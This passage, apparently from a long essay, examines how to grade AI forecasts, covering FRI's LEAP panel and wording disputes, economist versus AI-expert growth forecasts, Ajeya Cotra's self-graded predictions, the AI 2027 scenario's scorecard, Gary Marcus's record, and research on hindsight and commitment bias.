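FRI had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, including those from AI. This fits the AI Digest result, although four AI surprises and a few dozen other questions are limited evidence for judging beliefs about 2100.

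More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, so the result depends heavily on his opinion. Superforecasters put the probability of a YES at 1% and experts put it at 9%. A YES would favour the experts by nine to one, but a NO would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

### LEAP and the 23% that wasn't a probability

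FRI's newer project, LEAP, surveys a panel every month to follow how views change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel as made up of experts such as computer scientists, economists and technologists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

LEAP's best-known result caused a dispute over wording. In its first wave, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. FRI first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

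Readers pointed out that the panel had chosen between scenarios by how well they matched reality overall, so "rapid" could be the best match even if AI had cured no cancers. They also noticed that LEAP had asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030, rather than how probable each scenario was.

The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario can be very different from the chance they give that scenario of coming top. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average share of 23%. But the first gives "rapid" no chance of coming top, since one of the other two scenarios must get more votes, while the second gives it a 23% chance.

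FRI accepted the criticism and changed its report in November 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to pick the rapid scenario. The original sentence was much easier to quote, so some people will probably keep using it. The question can still be scored in 2030, but the panel itself will judge the outcome, and its members may have changed or may want their own forecasts vindicated.

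In 2026, Good Judgment, the company that maintains the pool of superforecasters, made a milder complaint in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It objected to how FRI's blog post summarized when superforecasters expected AI to beat a forecasting benchmark, and thought the full report was much less bullish. Good Judgment has an interest in how people see superforecasters, but it is generally worth checking a survey's question and full answers before quoting its headline.

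Most of LEAP's prominent forecasts are for 2030 or 2040, so its record is short. In the second wave, for example, LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance of this happening by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

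A YES resolution counts 2.7 to one in favour of a forecaster who said 81% over one who said 30%, whether the solution comes in 2026 or 2039. But an expert who gave 60% and spread it evenly over the years to 2040 would have put only about 5% on a solution by the end of 2026. Asking for a date would also test the panel's views on timing.

Some of LEAP's questions bear more directly on the disagreement about AGI than benchmark scores do. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), explains that the fourth wave was about whether AI will speed up the development of better AI, which some experts think could cause an explosion of capabilities. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the eighth wave FRI repeated a question from the first wave and asked about AGI dates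 and METR's time horizons. The time-horizon forecasts will be easy to check within a year or two. If people who expect AGI early make clearly different forecasts from people who expect it late, the results will be more informative than the AI Digest benchmarks were.

### Economists and AI specialists on the same questions

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tested whether economists expect little from AI and the people who build it expect a great deal, as is often said (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

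They asked for forecasts of the US economy, first overall and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Rapid progress means that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Unlike in the original LEAP question, they asked directly for the probability that expert judges would pick each scenario as the best match. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability.

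The median forecasts of annual GDP growth, averaged over the five years to each date, were:

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists and AI experts agree almost perfectly about 2030 and disagree substantially only about the distant future after rapid progress. An economy doubles in about 20 years if it grows by 3.5% a year, and in about 13 years if it grows by 5.3%.

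*AI's phony war?*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, argues that once both sides have to forecast, "the divide mostly vanishes—except where it matters most". These figures support that, as do LEAP's first three waves. In those waves, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave significantly different answers in only 32 of 408 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 20.

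Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the two sides stay far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground. It cites FRI's 2022 tournament, where the median superforecaster initially put the chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year before 2100 at 5%, and the median AI expert put it at 25%. After months of argument, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the AI experts' stayed at 25%. FRI then had 22 people with opposing views each spend 20 to 80 hours trying to understand the other side's arguments, and their views didn't converge either.

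That is good evidence that argument alone doesn't settle this disagreement. But it compares AI experts with superforecasters, who aren't a sample of economists. In the study by Karger and colleagues, superforecasters expected growth after rapid AI progress to be slightly faster than economists did.

The studies also measured different things. A median growth forecast gives little information about how likely the forecaster thinks extreme outcomes are. Two people can both think 2.5% is the most likely growth rate while one gives growth above 15% ten times the probability the other does. Forecasters can therefore agree about 2030 and still have a strong and lasting disagreement about whether explosive growth will ever happen.

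Neither side of the comparison is fully representative. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey, which took about eight hours. They paid experts $100 an hour and offered prizes for the best explanations, but paid nothing for accuracy. They also showed all participants historical growth figures, which may have moved the forecasts closer to past growth rates. The AI industry group came from research and engineering staff, whose views may be more moderate than those of famous executives. Asterisk Magazine cites a chart by the economist Tom Cunningham in which AI insiders predict growth of up to 30% a year, but people who write essays about explosive growth are more likely to appear on such a chart.

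Typical economists and typical AI specialists seem to disagree much less about the next few years than the public argument suggests. There is real disagreement about a more distant boom, and neither financial incentives nor debate has reduced it much.

Karger and colleagues also found that the economists disagree with each other mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham had argued that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. In the forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, disagreement about the economy within a given scenario accounted for 16.1% of the total variance, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

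The gap is less surprising than it looks. An economist in the lower part of the range gives rapid progress about a 7% chance, and one in the upper part gives it 20%. Since rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to their growth forecasts, this difference changes the overall forecast by about 0.13 percentage points. People may also have interpreted "rapid" differently, so some apparent disagreement about economics could be disagreement about AI. The paper considers this effect small.

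This finding means that a bet on growth can be a misleading test of someone's AI forecasts. A person can forecast AI's abilities correctly and still lose the bet, or be quite wrong about them and win by betting against growth.

### The median as a baseline

A group median gives an individual forecaster a baseline to beat. In FRI's tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, because people's separate mistakes partly cancel out. Mistakes that everyone shares don't cancel. If forecasters share an error of typical size *s* and each adds a personal error of typical size *r*, the average of *n* forecasts has a typical error of

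√(s² + r²/n).

If forecasters share an error of 5 points and each also has a personal error of 12, one person is typically off by 13 points and the average of 100 people by about 5. Adding another 10,000 people would barely reduce the error. Medians behave in much the same way, which is why 421 respondents could still miss AI revenue by half.

Forecasters can therefore show unusual insight by finding errors that the whole group shares. A forecast of $28 billion for AI revenue would have been impressive in January 2025, when the median was $16 billion. A forecast of 41% on FrontierMath would have been just as accurate but would have added almost nothing to the median of 40%. The tournament's median didn't beat simple trend extrapolation, so the trend is also a useful benchmark for individual forecasters.

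As with market prices, the forecasts being compared need to date from about the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st of 413 ranked forecasters in the AI Digest survey, but those who answered after OpenAI announced o3 had important information that he lacked. Among the 138 who answered before the announcement, he came 8th.

A forecaster can beat the median a few times by luck. Someone with an even chance of beating it on each of seven independent questions will beat it on at least five about 23% of the time, so about 90 of 400 such people would do so in one survey. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey that closed in January 2026. If it had the same number of questions, only about 20 of those 400 people would beat the median on at least five questions in both surveys.

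## Individuals who publish forecasts and grade them

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, came third of the 413 people ranked in AI Digest's survey for 2025. One high finish could be luck, but Cotra also publishes her forecasts with her reasons and grades them herself, sometimes months before they are due. Readers can therefore see how she reached her numbers and what she did when they looked wrong.

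### Cotra's numbers for 2026

She gave her survey answers on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, and overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She also forecast AI revenue of $17 billion, hardly better than the median answer of $16 billion. The actual figure was about $30 billion.

She first thought she had misread the revenue question, which asked for December's revenue multiplied by 12, and had forecast the companies' total revenue for the year instead. That total did come to about $17 billion. She then worked out that she must have got her figure by multiplying the survey's starting value, so a misreading hadn't caused the error. A less careful grader could have stopped at the first explanation and counted the forecast as correct.

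In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, with 4 hours 49 minutes. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but she chose a higher number because progress seemed to have sped up.

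Soon afterwards METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once. By early March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative. She now guessed the time horizon would be more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

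METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the latest models could do most of the tasks in its suite, so in November it switched to a new one. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

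Taken literally, Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours was very accurate, and her March correction to 100 hours was worse. The corrected figure was almost four times too high, an error equal to about seven months of progress at METR's latest estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months.

But the change of task suite makes both comparisons unreliable. Doubling Opus 4.5's figure every 3.6 months from December 2025 gives about 40 hours by November, so the new tasks probably produce lower numbers than the old ones would have. On the old tasks, the January forecast may have been too low after all, though the March one still looks too high. Cotra had expected METR to need new tasks and decided not to think too hard about how they would affect the number. She could have given two forecasts, one for the old suite and one for whatever METR ended up reporting.

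She also forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be taking in $110 billion a year in December 2026. She called this roughly a fivefold increase, but it is about 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion. Five times that figure would be about $150 billion.

Anthropic's $17 billion for the third quarter is equivalent to $68 billion a year. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that OpenAI was taking in more than $25 billion a year in the spring. Together that makes more than $93 billion, excluding xAI and any growth since. The December total will probably exceed $110 billion, so Cotra might have done better with the fivefold increase she described.

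### Ten tasks and the word "falsified"

Cotra's January post also listed an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. She graded all ten forecasts in August.

| Area | Given about 80% | By August | Given about 20% | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* like a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
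| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as a classic | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

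Cotra calls a task "falsified" once AI has done it, as if each item were a claim that AI can't do it. She uses the word even for tasks that she thought AI would probably manage. For example, she wrote that the *Pokémon* item seemed to have been falsified, although she had given AI an 80% chance of doing it and the result counted in her favour. Anyone who counted her "falsified" items as errors would mark several of her best forecasts wrong.

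She had expected AI to manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by 31 December. By mid-August it had managed about three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones, with more than four months left. Her impression was that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule. She couldn't have calculated an exact figure from her forecasts, because an 80% chance of success by December doesn't specify when she expected it.

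Her final score may not show whether she underestimated or overestimated AI. Suppose AI manages all five easier tasks and two harder ones by the end of the year. Her average Brier score will be 0.16, the same as if it managed four easier tasks and one harder one. But in the first case both surprises would come from AI doing more than she expected, while in the second, one would come from AI doing more and the other from AI doing less.

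Two AI models, Fable and Sol, did much of the grading. Fable judged that an AI had probably organised a children's party somewhere without anyone reporting it. Sol disagreed, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. Fable initially marked the four-minute video as achieved, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. Asking for specific examples seems a good rule for human graders too.

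Cotra had also given a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026. Several other forecasters told her this was high, but by March she thought it was about right. In August she was reluctant to raise it just because the smaller milestones had come early. She had chosen those tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and tasks like that tend to be easier for AI.

Cotra had changed her definition of the larger milestone by then. In January, the test was whether the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. In August, it was whether the company would rather lose those staff than its AI agents. She expects both tests to be met at about the same time, but anyone grading the 10% forecast should use the January test.

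### One scenario, several grades

The AI Futures Project had a harder time grading AI 2027 because the scenario mixes many kinds of prediction. For the numerical ones, the team estimated how fast reality had progressed relative to the scenario. Relative progress was slowest on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

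The team's headline figure of about 65% is an average across categories. When AI Futures Project staff averaged the 15 individual predictions instead, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had grown mostly as predicted. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight averaged about 53%.

The choice of average shifts the projected arrival of superintelligence by about a year. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would run from around May 2027 to mid-2028.

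The team preferred the lower figure because it was mostly unsure about what AI could do with a given amount of computing power, and counting seven predictions about the amount of computing power would obscure the results on that question. The reason is sensible, and the choice doesn't make the scenario look better. Still, if the team had fixed the weights when it published the scenario, readers wouldn't have to trust its later choice.

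A single prediction could get two grades. METR's time horizon at 80% reliability had grown at 1.04 times the pace projected by a central run of the team's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the team's published graph, which contained an error. The team reported both figures. The fairer grade for the public forecast is 0.66, because readers had seen the graph, but 1.04 is more useful for judging the model.

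The team had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. That made the scenario's later figures look further away, even though part of the original error was in estimating AI's effect at the time.

The story's qualitative predictions were more open to dispute. One reader took the prediction that developers would frequently update their models to mean retraining them every day or week on the latest news, and gave the team a B or B minus for it. In reply, the AI Futures Project pointed out that such continual learning doesn't appear in the scenario until early 2027. The team acknowledged that one passage, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when the scenario came out.

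Later in 2026 the team graded the scenario again and put progress at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace. It left out some of the older predictions this time, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the rise from 65% doesn't necessarily mean that AI had caught up. The scenario's biggest error was now about public attention to AI, which had barely moved in the poll the team used. The team wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed to be on more people's minds. A commenter replied that the team's impressions came disproportionately from people who already cared about AI. A member of the team agreed that readers with nothing else to go on should trust the poll. That was right, because any forecaster who misses on one measure can find a more favorable one afterwards.

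Outsiders disagreed even more in November. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that events had moved several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline. His evidence was METR's study of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the speedup.

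AI 2027 forecast that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If AI caused all of the doubling at Anthropic, the actual speedup is slightly above that forecast. If AI caused 60% of it, the speedup from AI was about 1.6 times, which is below the forecast. METR's range includes both figures.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, drew the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Real work there was messier than the benchmarks, and the length of tasks that AI could reliably finish at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less, and METR's study covers only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they looked at.

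### The story from 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, wrote an earlier scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, describing each year up to 2026. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and found it "frighteningly accurate".

Kokotajlo had predicted chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then "bureaucracies" of models that call on one another and check one another's work, now called agent scaffolds. He expected companies to be spending over $100 million on training by 2023 and to earn it back that year. He dated the US-China fight over chips to 2024, two years later than it happened, and expected useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026.

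He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He thought developers would make agents by training language models on games such as *Diplomacy*, but they mostly used problems in coding, mathematics and web research. His largest miss was the story's political prediction that AI propaganda and censorship would split Americans into separate internets, with liberals and conservatives using different technology.

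Kokotajlo said he had basically missed this, then added that AI's influence might be as large as he had predicted without anyone realising. That may be true, but it is hard to know what would count as a miss if the prediction could be right without anyone seeing the effect. He also admitted that his forecasts about chip factories weren't quantitative enough to grade properly.

Selection may account for some of this apparent success, since many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and a magazine is much more likely to revisit a scenario that turned out well. But the order of the technical steps in Kokotajlo's scenario was specific and unusual for its time, so luck probably doesn't explain why he got it right, though he thought he was lucky with the exact years.

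Collier asked how much this success should raise her trust in AI 2027. Kokotajlo answered "not zero, but not infinite either", and noted that the newer scenario has more technological transitions to get right. His record supports his sense of which technical step comes next more than it supports his account of how governments and the public will react, which much of AI 2027 also depends on.

### Sixteen out of seventeen

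Gary Marcus's score looks better than either of theirs. At the end of 2025, he counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for the year as correct.

Many of the 17 predictions were easy. *Review of past predictions* lists them all, and nine say that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, hallucinations, reasoning errors and weak US regulation. Three of the nine are separate predictions that generative AI would make mistakes, and they could hardly have been wrong. Marcus also predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce within the year.

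Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* collects questions about Marcus's predictions. In November 2025 the crowd gave the workforce prediction a 99.9% chance of being right and AGI a 4% chance of arriving by the end of the year. By November the answers were more obvious than they had been in January. But even in January, few forecasters would have expected AI to replace a tenth of all workers in 12 months.

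If each prediction had a 95% chance of coming true, Marcus should have expected about 16 correct out of 17. His score is therefore good evidence that his confidence was justified, but weak evidence that he knew something other people didn't. It is stronger evidence against the people he was arguing with, such as Elon Musk, who had predicted AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Anyone who believed Musk now has reason to trust Marcus more on that question.

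Marcus left his riskier predictions out of his count, though readers would learn more from them. He had listed six with medium confidence and two with low confidence. One of these was that 2025 could well be the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion by October.

Some of Marcus's predictions for 2026 are bolder. He expected people to remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble, though he allowed that valuations might "go up before they fall". Anthropic's blockbuster stock-market debut in autumn 2026 makes the prediction look poor so far, but with that caveat no rise in valuations can fully refute it. He also predicted that his predictions would do worse in 2026 than in 2025 because the field was becoming more open-minded, a prediction that will prove correct if the others fail.

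### Memory and hindsight

A written forecast lets people check what they expected without relying on memory. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on benchmarks and too low on AI's real-world use. She felt she had made the opposite errors in earlier years, but she couldn't check because she hadn't registered clear predictions then.

Psychologists have good evidence that such impressions are unreliable. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave students a passage about a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. The students who didn't know gave a Gurkha victory 21%, while another group, told that the Gurkhas had won, gave it 38%.

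Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then asked students to estimate the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

A dated record fixes the memory problem, but readers can still find an outcome obvious once they know it. In January 2026, a forecaster might have given AI an 80% chance of solving the olympiad's hardest problem. That looks too low by late 2026, but the leading models had just failed the hardest problem of 2025 when the forecast was made. A market price or survey median from the same day also helps here, because it shows what others expected at the time.

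Keeping records also gives forecasters feedback, but only if the results come soon enough to use. Cotra learned something from her tasks within seven months. The AI Futures Project learned from 2025 that it had overestimated the pace of progress, and its members moved their forecast dates later. But most of the alarming events in AI 2027 happen in 2027 or later, so grading its predictions for 2025 can't test them directly.

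### Audiences and lenient grades

Knowing that others will check a judgment can improve it. In a 1987 experiment by Philip Tetlock and Jae Il Kim, people read how strangers had answered part of a personality test and predicted their other answers. Some learned before reading that they would have to justify their predictions to an interviewer. This group made more accurate predictions, with more appropriate confidence, than people who learned this only after reading or who didn't have to justify anything.

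Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review, however, that accountability helps most when people don't know what their audience thinks and expect it to care about accuracy. People who know their audience's views tend to move towards them. Many AI forecasters know their audience's views well. Marcus had 50,000 subscribers when he published his 2025 list, and most of them probably doubted that AGI was close.

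Bold forecasts also attract more attention. Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 in a convenience sample had overestimated AI, and noted that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complained that this was Musk's failed 2025 prediction with a later date, and that the press rarely mentions the earlier one. Musk ignored Marcus's offers to bet on both predictions, as he had in 2022.

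People who grade their own forecasts can be generous graders. Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report publishes all its verdicts in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The latest year was worse, with two hits out of ten.

Some of the hits are doubtful. One prediction from 2021 was that small models would match the best score on an image test with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model counted as a hit scored 89.53%, below the best score of 90.88%, and had about a fifth of the parameters. Another prediction was that a large AI company would acquire or build a company making chips for running AI models. The report counted this as a hit because Sam Altman was reportedly raising money and large cloud companies were designing their own chips.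 According to a note, the 2024 edition had broadened the wording to include "builds".

Without these two, the hit rate would fall to 45%. Readers can make this correction only because the report gives reasons for its verdicts, which most forecasters don't do. Harsh grading would also distort the record, but people seldom grade themselves harshly. Marcus did in September 2026, when he estimated that AI had solved about zero of the tasks in his bet with Brundage, but a low count favors his side of the bet.

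### Commitment and changing one's mind

Publishing a forecast can also make it harder to abandon. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard asked students to compare the lengths of lines after seeing wrong answers that seemed to come from other students. Students who hadn't written down their own answer beforehand went along with the group's wrong answers about 25% of the time. Those who first wrote their answer on a pad and then erased it went along 16% of the time. The rate was about 6% both for those who wrote their answer on paper and signed it and for those who wrote it on paper they expected to throw away.

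Commitment helped these students because the group was wrong. It may also help a forecaster who sticks to a published number when people on social media panic. But sticking to a forecast is harmful when there is good new evidence against it. The equal results for the two kinds of paper also suggest that keeping a forecast private may not remove the pressure to stick to it, since people can want to be consistent with their own notes.

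Barry Staw's 1976 experiment shows a drawback of being personally responsible for a choice. He asked 240 business students to act as company executives. Some chose which of two divisions would get research money, and the rest were told that somebody else had chosen. Some students in each group then learned that the chosen division had done badly, and all of them divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students gave a failing division about $13 million on average if they had chosen it themselves, and between $9 million and $10 million if somebody else had.

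Forecasters can defend an old view without noticing, especially when their method needs many judgement calls. In 2026 the AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate when AI would automate coding, and Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that all three gave him nearly the same answer. But he had chosen the inputs for all three. The team acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. Its members had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Eli Lifland had already seen results from a simplified model. The agreement between the methods would be stronger evidence if a different person had set the inputs for each one.

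These problems need different remedies:

| Problem | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | A dated probability with reasons and that day's market price or survey median | Readers may still find the outcome obvious |
| Safe questions | Letting somebody else choose the questions | The forecaster may know little about some of them |
| Lenient grades | An outside grader, the original wording and weights fixed in advance | Outsiders have opinions too |
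| Bold claims for attention | Printing a person's earlier forecasts beside the new one | The press has to bother |
| Reluctance to change | Regular updates that leave the old numbers visible | Someone has to decide which number to grade |

One solution to the last difficulty is to grade every version of a forecast for as long as it stood. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours was 0.17 doublings below the 27 hours METR later reported. If her guess of 100 hours replaced it at the start of March, her forecast was 1.9 doublings too high for the remaining ten months, and her average error for the year was about 1.7 doublings. This grade is harsh, given the change of suite, but the method stops forecasters from publishing two numbers and later claiming the better one.
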